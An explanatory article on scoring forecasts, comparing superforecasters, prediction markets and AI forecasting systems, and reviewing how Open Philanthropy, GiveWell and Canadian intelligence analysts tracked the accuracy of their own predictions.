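The researcher then forecasts 20 committee votes that everyone expects to be close. They give the likelier side 60% each time and are right on 14, for a score of 0.22. A colleague who says 80% each time and is right on 12 scores 0.28.

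| | Researcher | Colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bills, one of which becomes law | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.10 worse |
| 20 close votes | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.06 better |

The last column is a relative score, which is one's own penalty minus the other person's, averaged across questions. A hard question raises both penalties, so most of the effect of difficulty cancels out.

The two forecasts also have to date from the same day. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters' forecasts for 16 US Senate races with prices on the prediction market Polymarket, both from the day before the November election. The comparison is by Good Judgment, a company that sells the superforecasters' forecasts. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and the market 0.101 (lower is better), assuming that Mary Peltola won Alaska, which was still too close to call.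 If Peltola lost, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. About two-fifths of the gap between 0.086 and 0.101 came from Iowa, where superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave 43%.

In Kansas, superforecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance a week before that comparison, when the market was at 38%. By the day before the election, the superforecasters were at 55% and the market was at 53%. Comparing the superforecasters' earlier 52% with the market's later 53% would have made the market look slightly more accurate.

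Readers of a published table can easily miss that its forecasts were made on different dates. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities for political events from experts, Metaculus and three AI systems, and warns that the dates differ. One AI company made its forecasts on June 16, the experts had until July 27, and the Metaculus figures are from August 11.

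A researcher can write down their own probability, then record that day's probability from Metaculus or Polymarket in another column of the log. Few sites will have a question as narrow as whether one state's attorney general will fine an AI developer. When no site does, the researcher can compare their forecast with a colleague's or with a simple rule, such as "nothing changes" or "the recent trend continues".

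### Graded forecasts about AI

Simple rules can be hard to beat. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

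AI was an exception, because it changed quickly. On four questions about AI performance, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

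The resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, energy, carbon capture and AI progress, but apparently not AI law or regulation. People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so it gave little help in deciding whose long-range warnings to believe.

In a more recent test, AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the results. Most respondents found the survey through posts on X or AI Digest's newsletter. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

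| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating to medium | 60% likely | Yes |
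| OpenAI raises its model autonomy rating to medium | 65% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological and nuclear rating to high | 30% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion rating to high | 40% likely | Void |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

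The median forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks. The largest errors were on revenue and public concern. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, even though these respondents probably expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else, and public concern was less than a third of the forecast. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

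None of the eleven questions asked about legislation. The four closest to policy were about OpenAI's risk ratings, and the median forecasts on the three that resolved have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but one reason for the errors was that some respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on hacking tests, because such scores would attract scrutiny. Companies reported them anyway. The fourth question, on persuasion, was not scored because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025. Forecasts about a company's voluntary commitments should allow for the company changing them.

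The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has the longest of these records. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the report grades them itself. Of the 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, it counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, which is 48% right, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. The predictions have no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check their calibration. Most describe unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing, so 48% could be impressive, but it is hard to tell without anyone else's forecasts of the same events.

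The report's breakdown by topic covers 57 predictions from editions up to 2024. Six are about policy (three hits, two partial hits and one miss) and four are about geopolitics (one hit, one partial hit and two misses). The misses were more often wrong about timing than direction. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. That didn't happen, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls.

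Policy researchers are likely to face the same problem, because a government can act as predicted but later than the predicted date. One of the State of AI Report's open predictions is that within the year a US state will require businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' AI agents. A researcher who expects such a requirement but doubts the date could give separate probabilities for 2027 and 2029.

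Past underestimates of AI progress don't mean that forecasts should simply be bolder, because bold forecasts can also overshoot. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives another example of an underestimate. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of mathematics' most famous open questions, that year, and it solved one within months. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, however, checks a well-known scenario of very rapid progress and finds that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had assumed. Most of this shortfall arose because the scenario's writers had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025.

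### AI systems on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and the other half come from sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

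The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives a final probability. A test comparing Cassi's system with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap this large would appear about 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters.

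AI models caught up with superforecasters sooner than many people expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

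Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. It points out that the human scores come from forecasts made in July 2024 by superforecasters who worked largely alone and barely updated, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. It also argues that many market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are nothing like the questions decision makers ask. It notes that one older model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so AI systems may be copying the market.

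The objection about dates is sound, even though Good Judgment has a business to protect, and the Forecasting Research Institute says that its comparison grows less reliable over time. The Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges that the superforecasters and the newest models have no questions in common, so the Institute has to adjust for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.017 better than the market's on their 57 resolved questions from 2024, and Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on a later set of questions. Ranking one above the other assumes that the market was equally hard to beat in both periods.

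Dominus also tested the objection about copying. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to a scale on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. On market questions, someone who submitted the price supplied with each question would have scored about 71. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 scored significantly lower than that. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Submitting the more recent price from the day the forecasts were due would have earned only about 72. Copying therefore can't easily explain Cassi's result, although Cassi's lead over the market could still be luck. The superforecasters also had the supplied prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% was "about right".

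The published scores can also change without any new forecasts. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the scale depends on the difficulty of the whole question pool. Comparing Cassi's August score with the human score from April would give the wrong winner or exaggerate the gap.

Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by October superforecasters scored 68.9 overall and the best AI systems scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't, which is much better than guessing but far from certainty. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in the autumn of 2026, but they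 don't seem to have appeared in its results by early December.

### Professional forecasters against bots

Metaculus has a better way of comparing people with machines. It gives both the same questions in the same period and hides the humans' answers from the bots. In each round, ten people with strong records, whom it calls Pro Forecasters, face a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus compared them on 99 questions in the spring of 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the latest comparison on December 1. A score below zero means that the bots did worse:

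| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros have won every time, but the summer result is so close that it could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Good Judgment's July article cited Metaculus's finding that Pros led "by a large margin", which was true of the results up to 2025 but no longer holds. Individual Pros are also losing ground. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

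The results depend heavily on which bots are included. The ten best nearly matched the Pros in the summer, but the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08 because averaging couldn't make up for the many weak forecasters.

AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, on August 20, 2026 in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament where people and bots compete directly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) likens these to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests. De Neufville, an experienced forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close.

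Most of this evidence comes from short-term questions with clear answers. A typical question in the spring round was whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Policy work needs more conditional forecasts, and AI systems seem weaker at those. Alexander, after talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that it tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The researchers thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions in November 2026, and they are preparing a new test.

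Causal questions are harder still, because nobody can see what would have happened under a different policy. The Institute's researchers are trying to address this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe what follows, which lets them check a forecast of that decision's effect. Success in the game wouldn't show that a model can predict the effect of an AI law, but failure would be a reason to doubt that it can.

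### Practising alongside a model

A learner who sees a model's probability first will probably end up close to it and never find out what they would have said. A better method is to write down one's own estimate, ask the model, enter a final number, and later score all three. Employers who set forecasting tests face a similar problem with applicants who use AI.

Suppose that after a year a learner's initial estimates score 0.19, the model's score 0.15, and the learner's final estimates, made after consulting the model, score 0.17. The learner improved by consulting the model but would have done better by copying it. If the final estimates scored 0.13, the learner would seem to have information that the model's estimates didn't reflect. It takes hundreds of questions to be confident about gaps this small, but individual disagreements are useful much sooner. If the learner gives the FRONTIER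 Act a 15% chance of becoming law by January 3 and the model gives it 2%, the model's reasons may show that the learner forgot the bill must also pass the Senate.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's research and other work, cites a study of 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, improved forecasting accuracy by 24–28%. But better forecasts with an assistant don't show that people have learned to forecast without one. Harford compares this to having a model write an essay. However good the essay is, the person who asked for it has missed the thinking that goes into drafting. Harford also cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes finding that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization. A person who only reads a machine's forecast is unlikely to get that benefit.

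Pastcasting works badly with a model as a practice partner, because the model may have learned the outcome in training, and telling it to forget doesn't work. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models told to pretend they didn't know the answers still had a large advantage over models that really didn't know them. Questions about the next few months avoid this problem. The system that tied with the superforecasters was also a specialized one, and Alexander estimates that general-purpose models, such as the chat models learners are likely to use, are about six months behind specialized ones.

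At the June 2026 panel covered by Harvard Kennedy School, Tetlock called it strange to work so hard on making people better forecasters when AI might soon match or overtake the best of them. Ezra Karger, who leads ForecastBench, didn't want to abandon human forecasting. Karger thought researchers too often start from the academic literature, and that their forecasts would be more useful if they started from the problems policymakers face.

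Tetlock's point is persuasive for short-term questions with clear resolution criteria. A policy researcher who spends a hundred hours learning to estimate the odds of a committee vote may still forecast slightly worse than a service that answers in minutes. Some practice is still necessary, because someone who has never made and scored forecasts will struggle to notice when a model's 40% should be 4%. Beyond that, time spent choosing questions is probably more useful. A model could forecast very well whether the President will sign H.R. 9925, and the forecast could still mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the bill's rules will become law as part of a larger bill.

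Checking an AI system's reasons is also worth practising. A learner can easily check whether the model searched for recent information. In one live test cited in *AI forecasting in 2026*, removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times as bad. The same source reports that bots sometimes mistake an open question for a resolved one and answer with near-certainty. It is harder to spot when a forecast relies on the market it is being compared with. When the Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions, the system did no worse than the market, but its explanation for one forecast cited heavy reliance on market-based trackers, according to Good Judgment. A researcher who averaged that forecast with the market price would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

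Fluent reasons are not a sign of accuracy, just as long explanations were not in Karvetski and colleagues' study. Harford observes that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly. Checking the facts is safer than judging the prose. The learner can also change one fact and ask again in a new conversation. If a model gives the Senate's lack of time as the reason a bill will fail, its estimate of the bill's chance of passing should rise when the question adds three more working weeks. If the estimate stays the same, the stated reason probably had little influence on it.

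## Scoring forecasts inside an organization

An organization can collect scored forecasts much faster than one researcher, because many people contribute. It can also ask them about its upcoming decisions. But its forecasters have managers and careers, which may give them reasons to misstate their beliefs. The best-documented case close to AI governance is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funds work in the field.

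### From a grant write-up to a dashboard

According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, staff began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016 to make explicit the predictions already implicit in their decisions. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, describes the system that grew out of this. Staff who investigated a grant wrote up the case for it and could include predictions in an optional section. The instructions suggested scanning the rest of the write-up for "expectations or worries" to turn into forecasts. One investigator, for example, gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 1, 2018.

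After Open Philanthropy approved a grant, the predictions went into a database. If the grant came up for renewal, the investigator had to find out how it had gone anyway, so they marked the predictions true, false or "not assessed" then. Otherwise the investigator scored them after they came due. The database then produced a calibration curve for each investigator and each team, with credible intervals to show how much of the gap between stated probabilities and actual results could be luck.

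Luke Muehlhauser argued internally that the system would do more than make people better forecasters. With a numerical forecast, whoever approves the grant can see whether "seems likely" means 55% or 90%, and the forecast records what the investigator expected of the grantee. A funder can also check whether its predictions came true, even though it may never learn whether its grant caused a success. The same is true of a think tank that will never know whether its briefing changed a vote.

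### Good calibration, weak discrimination

By March 16, 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of the 1,345 that were ready to score, they had marked 743 true or false. The Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, and discrimination was 0.037. Because 382 of the predictions came true and 361 did not, outcome uncertainty was almost exactly 0.250. The remaining term follows from Murphy's formula:

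$$\text{calibration error} = 0.217 + 0.037 - 0.250 = 0.004$$

The square root of 0.004 is about 0.06, so the stated probabilities typically differed from how often the events happened by about six percentage points. That is good calibration by any standard in the earlier sections.

The clearest exception was staff forecasts above 90%, where five of the eight events happened. Eight is a tiny sample, but if each event had a 95% chance, three or more misses would occur less than 1% of the time. The eight forecasts were 1% of the total, but if they averaged about 95%, they accounted for roughly a quarter of the calibration error.

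Open Philanthropy's staff were well calibrated but did little better than a coin because they seldom knew enough to make confident forecasts, and their probabilities reflected that. A forecaster who gives half of all events a 30% chance and the other half a 70% chance, and is exactly right about both groups, has a calibration error of zero but a discrimination of only 0.04 and a Brier score of 0.21. Open Philanthropy's record was close to this. About half of its scored predictions had probabilities above 40% and no higher than 70%, and fewer than one in five were at or below 20% or above 80%.

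Muehlhauser's explanation is that people can become well calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, while discrimination requires them to gather evidence about each question. Most of the forecasts took seconds or minutes. Prieto was unsure whether spending more time on each one would be worthwhile, since investigators have other work and calibration alone is useful. The choice of questions could also have lowered discrimination, because someone who scans a write-up for worries will tend to find things that could go either way and leave out the easy calls that would have raised it.

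For comparison, untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project scored 0.21 on the same scale, and the Metaculus community averaged 0.150 in May 2022. Both groups answered different questions and could update their forecasts, whereas a grant investigator submitted one number and never revised it.

*How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto 2022), a set of slides from a June 2022 workshop, adds that staff did not seem to be getting more accurate over time. This doesn't prove that the feedback failed, because the questions may have changed over those years, but it gives no support to the hope that scoring alone improves accuracy. Longer-range forecasts were about as accurate as shorter-range ones, and Prieto suspects this is because investigators avoided long-range questions that looked hopeless.

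No newer scored results seem to be public. Coefficient Giving still says its grantmakers often make probabilistic predictions about grants. It closed its Forecasting Fund on March 30, 2026, but that fund paid for other people's forecasting projects, so the closure is weak evidence about the internal practice.

### Forecasts that depend on the organization's own work

GiveWell, which researches and recommends grants mainly in global health, gathered its forecasts into a database in 2023. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports that its researchers had made 660 forecasts between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had resolved. The researchers were mildly overconfident at both ends of the scale. Events they thought unlikely happened somewhat more often than predicted, and events they thought likely happened somewhat less often. For instance, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged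 17%, but 25% of those events happened.

Some of GiveWell's forecasts were about the results of analyses that its own researchers planned to do, and they came due before the analyses were finished. GiveWell considered this problem more important than the score. For example, in January 2022 it funded a programme that provides chlorine dispensers for drinking water. Researchers gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 they would estimate the programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. By then, there wasn't enough new data to update the estimate, so nobody could score the forecast.

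An AI policy institute could easily make the same mistake. The forecast "Our evaluation will find that the law reduced reported incidents" depends on the evaluation being finished, and the forecaster's colleagues control when that happens. The institute could instead forecast the completion date and the finding separately, with the second forecast due whenever the evaluation appears. The institute would probably learn more from the first. GiveWell concluded that it and the organizations it funds are often too optimistic about timelines, much like the researcher in the invented log who expected three jobs to be finished on time.

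GiveWell planned to repeat the analysis every year, train its researchers and run a forecasting tournament for staff. No later analysis of its whole record seems to have appeared.

### Intelligence analysts who were too cautious

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts worked for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises the Privy Council Office and other senior officials. A typical forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

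| | Open Philanthropy | Canadian unit |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts scored | 743 | 1,514 |
| Calibration error | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Discrimination | 0.037 | 0.182 |
| Outcome uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| Brier score | 0.217 | 0.074 |

The Canadian analysts had four times Open Philanthropy's calibration error but a far better score. Their forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes (0.182 divided by 0.240), compared with about 15% for Open Philanthropy's. The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases.

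Most of the calibration error in the forecasts Mandel and Barnes studied came from underconfidence. They found that changing every 75% to 90% and every 25% to 10% would have made the forecasts much better calibrated. But the same rule also turned 90% into certainty, and they warn other organizations not to copy it without first studying their own forecasts. Readers who know that a unit is cautious may also be adjusting its numbers in their heads already, so recalibrated forecasts would lead them to correct for the same bias twice.

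The data have some weaknesses. Barnes directed the division whose forecasts the study scored, although two outside experts judged the outcomes. The main analysis also left out about 20% of the numerical forecasts because they were too vague to settle clearly. When Mandel and Barnes gave these forecasts partial outcomes, the Brier score rose only to 0.090, which is still very good.

In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) raise the more serious possibility that the questions were easy. Most of the forecasts (59%) looked less than six months ahead, and more than half received a penalty of 0 or 0.01, which requires near-certainty in the right direction. Mandel and Barnes had experts rate the difficulty of each forecast, but only after the events, when hindsight makes many outcomes look obvious. Nobody else forecast the same questions, so there is no relative score to show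 whether they were easy. The best teams in the IARPA tournament had similar Brier scores over similar periods, but on different questions.

Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 later Canadian forecasts that used words such as "likely", which they converted to numbers. These forecasts were also accurate and underconfident.

### What accountability and review may have contributed

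Forecasting was a core part of the Canadian analysts' job, while Open Philanthropy's investigators did it alongside other work. One analyst drafted each Canadian forecast, usually after consulting other experts and officials, and a manager reviewed it. The published record therefore measures the work of a group, and some of the discrimination may have come from colleagues who caught errors.

Accountability is a plausible reason for the caution. People are usually more overconfident on hard questions, but these analysts were more underconfident on forecasts rated harder and on those rated more important to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes argue that analysts who must defend their judgments to sceptical managers and officials take care not to overstate them, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences. Tetlock and Mellers point out that the Brier score penalizes a missed event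 and a false alarm equally, while the public does not. An analyst who believes the chance of war is 3% therefore has a good reason to write 10%.

None of this shows how much review helped, because the unit had no comparable group of analysts working without it. Better evidence on accountability comes from the final year of the IARPA tournament, when the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned more than a thousand volunteers to be held accountable for their accuracy, for following good reasoning practices, for both, or for neither. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) report the results in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. Over ten months, all the accountable groups beat the unaccountable one. People judged only on accuracy were more accurate than those judged only on their reasoning, and the gap grew with time. But those judged on their reasoning wrote explanations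 that were more useful to other forecasters. People judged on both were more accurate than those judged on reasoning alone and shared knowledge better than those judged on accuracy alone.

The combination seems the most suitable for a policy institute, whose staff have to learn from each other's memos. But the volunteers' salaries weren't at stake, and the organizers resolved the questions, so the experiment can't show what happens when employees score their own forecasts.

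Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, worry that constant warnings about overconfidence will mainly make analysts underconfident. Such a warning would have improved the boldest forecasts by Open Philanthropy's staff but made the Canadian forecasts worse.

### What AI governance groups have made public

Outside Coefficient Giving, there is very little public evidence that AI governance organizations score their own forecasts. RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) don't seem to have published any account of scoring their analysts' forecasts, or any results.

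Several of these groups work on forecasting, which is different from scoring their own judgments. RAND runs a public forecasting programme that absorbed an earlier CSET project, and IAPS has held a workshop to predict the US government's role in building advanced AI. An institute can use a programme like RAND's to learn what a crowd thinks about a bill, but not to check whether its own memos have been right.

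Individual credentials are another partial substitute. The website for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, notes that one of the scenario's contributors ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. This is stronger evidence than an employer's private praise because it compares the contributor with others in the same contest. However, it covers only one person's answers to RAND's questions, not the group's predictions about AI progress.

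AI companies also make forecasts that matter for governance. By 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing risks from its models, included informal forecasts of how much models would improve between rounds of safety testing. The company aimed to make these forecasts reliable enough to use in judging risk, but it doesn't seem to have published scores for them. Scores would be especially useful here because a forecast that is too low could leave a dangerous ability undetected until the next round.

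Some groups may keep good records that they can't share. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum debate under the post *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a successful prediction-market trader argued that nearly $100 million of charitable funding had produced no demonstrably better decisions. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its research had informed some very important decisions, but many of the details had to stay private. That may well be true, but outsiders can't learn from private cases. An institute could release its number of forecasts, calibration curve and share of overdue items without revealing any questions.

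Forecasting records are lacking outside AI governance too. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organizations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts.

### Pairing experts with forecasters

Peter Wildeford of IAPS recommends dividing the work between subject experts and practised forecasters. The experts break the question down and set out the reasons for and against. The forecasters are usually worse at breaking questions down but better at turning the breakdown into a probability. When accuracy matters most, Wildeford recruits a small panel of both. Members make estimates alone, discuss them as a group, and then revise them alone. The final answer is a weighted average of the revised estimates. The procedure resembles the Delphi method, which RAND developed.

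On the earlier question of whether a state attorney general will fine an AI developer within a year, a lawyer who has dealt with the office might know that a case requires a 90-day formal warning and a technical investigator, whom the office has not hired. A forecaster would ask how often similar offices have fined anyone in the first year of a new law. That comparison could keep the lawyer from giving too much weight to the details of one promising case, but the forecaster might never learn about the missing investigator without the lawyer's help.

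GiveWell (2025) used a similar mix in March 2025, when it collected forecasts from 11 outside experts, 25 superforecasters, its own researchers and Metaculus users. It treated the results as one of many pieces of information.

Wildeford credits the idea to Tetlock's research. It makes sense, but no AI governance group seems to have published scores comparing such panels with experts or forecasters working alone. The division of labour could also backfire on AI questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress even more than experts did. A forecaster who moved those experts' estimates towards historical rates would have made them less accurate. An institute that tries the method should keep every member's first estimate so it can later score the experts, the forecasters and the final average separately.

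### Who writes the forecasts and who scores them

At Open Philanthropy, the same person usually made and scored a forecast. The investigator knew the grant best and was the grantee's main contact, so nobody else could score most predictions without much more work. Prieto acknowledges that investigators may have chosen easy events or resolved unclear cases in their own favour, even unintentionally.

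People who forecast their own projects face a stronger temptation to be optimistic. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compares the predictions of doctors leading trials with what happened. On average, the doctors gave their trials a 72% chance of closing on time, but only 13% did. Their Brier score on that question was 0.52, about twice as bad as answering 50% every time. Open Philanthropy's forecasts were much better calibrated, perhaps partly because grant investigators are one step removed from the project. A researcher predicting the fate of their own proposal is in the same position as the doctors, so a colleague should make a second forecast.

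Handing everything to outsiders creates other problems. According to Prieto, they would see confidential information, would need long conversations with investigators to understand the grants, and might annoy grantees by pressing them for answers. Question writers might also choose questions that are easy to settle but irrelevant to the grant.

A reasonable compromise is to have the person who knows the project write the forecasts and a colleague from another team score a random fifth of them without seeing the probabilities. Some disagreement is normal. The two experts who judged the Canadian outcomes agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both examined. If colleagues disagree much more often than that, the resolution criteria are too vague, and if their disagreements mostly favour the forecaster, the scoring is too lenient.

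### Whether scores should affect pay

Paying people for good Brier scores mainly rewards them for choosing easy questions. Suppose a researcher has made 20 serious forecasts with an average penalty of 0.22, then adds 20 near-certainties at 97%, such as "the committee will still exist in June", and all of them come true. The average falls to 0.11, though the researcher's judgment hasn't improved. Prieto was "very scared" of this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which people find ways to improve a measure that has become a target without improving what it stands for. The danger was greatest because investigators chose and scored their own predictions.

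A shared list of questions would prevent this trick, but a manager would need each researcher to answer hundreds of them to tell skill from luck, and few researchers will answer that many. A bonus based on 20 forecasts would depend mostly on luck.

If scores have no consequences at all, people may stop bothering with the forecasts. Managers can make it part of the job for staff to write forecasts before important decisions, settle them on time and discuss their worst misses. Staff would then be accountable for keeping an honest record, but wouldn't lose money over a bold forecast that failed.

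### What to do with overdue forecasts

In March 2022, Open Philanthropy had 487 predictions that were overdue for scoring, more than a third of those that had come due. Many belonged to active grants, whose predictions staff didn't score until renewal. Another 115 were "not assessed" because the wording was vague, checking would have taken too long, a condition had not been met, or the grant had never happened. A further 57 had no end date, so staff could mark them true but never false.

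This backlog of overdue predictions could change the headline result. If their Brier scores eventually averaged 0.30, the combined score would be 0.25, the same as always answering 50%. If they averaged 0.15, it would be 0.19. Nobody outside the organization can tell which is closer. Predictions about active grants could score better than average if successful projects tend to continue, or worse if investigators put off recording bad news.

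Simple rules for clearing a backlog of unsettled forecasts introduce biases. Counting them all as false penalizes people who predicted that something would happen, even if it did and nobody checked. Voiding them all lets people escape bad results by waiting. It is better to set a scoring date when someone writes a forecast, keep that date even if the project ends, and give a named person half a day each quarter to find out what happened. If there isn't time to settle every forecast, that person can check a random sample, which is fairer than checking the easiest ones. Any published score should appear next to the number of forecasts still unsettled.

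### How a forecast enters a decision

Prieto reports that some staff at Open Philanthropy did not find the predictions valuable, partly because they were disconnected from decisions. The predictions section was optional, and its contents went into the database only after a grant was approved. The questions also had limited use in choosing grants. A 70% chance that a grantee will hire three researchers is little help in judging what the money would achieve unless the investigator also estimates the chance without the grant. If that chance is 65%, the grant adds only five percentage points, so the hiring is a weak reason to make it.

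Only one of the two forecasts can be scored, but making both forces the investigator to state how much difference they expect the grant to make. Prieto also wondered whether investigators should spend less time on individual grants and more on broad strategic questions. An AI policy institute might ask whether Congress will pass any binding safety rules by the end of 2028. The answer could affect its whole research programme, whereas one partner's hiring plans would not.

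Giving forecasts more influence over decisions creates an incentive to distort them. Suppose an institute will spend 200 hours on comments about a bill only if its chance of passing is at least 10%. A researcher who wants to do the work and believes the chance is 6% now has a reason to write 12%. The researcher then gets the project, and if the bill fails, their Brier penalty rises only from 0.0036 to 0.0144.

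The institute can reduce the temptation by averaging the researcher's forecast with those of two colleagues who have no stake in the project, and collecting all three before the meeting. It should also treat 10% as a prompt for discussion, since a bill with a 6% chance may still deserve comments if other legislators are likely to copy its text.

The person making the decision needs to see the number too. In the Canadian unit, probabilities appeared only in internal drafts. Mandel explained in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, that analysts used them as a reminder of what their words were supposed to mean, with "almost certain" standing for 90%. The officials who received the final reports saw only the words. Mandel and Irwin found that the forecasts lose much of their accuracy when readers interpret such terms for themselves. A director who reads "unlikely" as 30% when the analyst meant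 5% would approve the 200 hours of work even though the analyst's forecast was too low to justify it.

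## Using forecasts as a hiring test

An employer who wants accurate forecasts could try to hire people who already make them. People differ in forecasting skill, and the differences last for years. But luck strongly affects scores on a short test, and no study seems to have checked whether accurate forecasters do better work in AI governance.

### What an employer can test

A calibration quiz gives a result the same day because it uses questions whose answers are already known. Applicants state their confidence in each answer, which shows how well they know the limits of their knowledge. If the employer grades only calibration, applicants can game the quiz by stating 50% confidence in every answer. Grading by Brier score prevents this, but the result then also depends on how much the applicant knows about the quiz's subjects.

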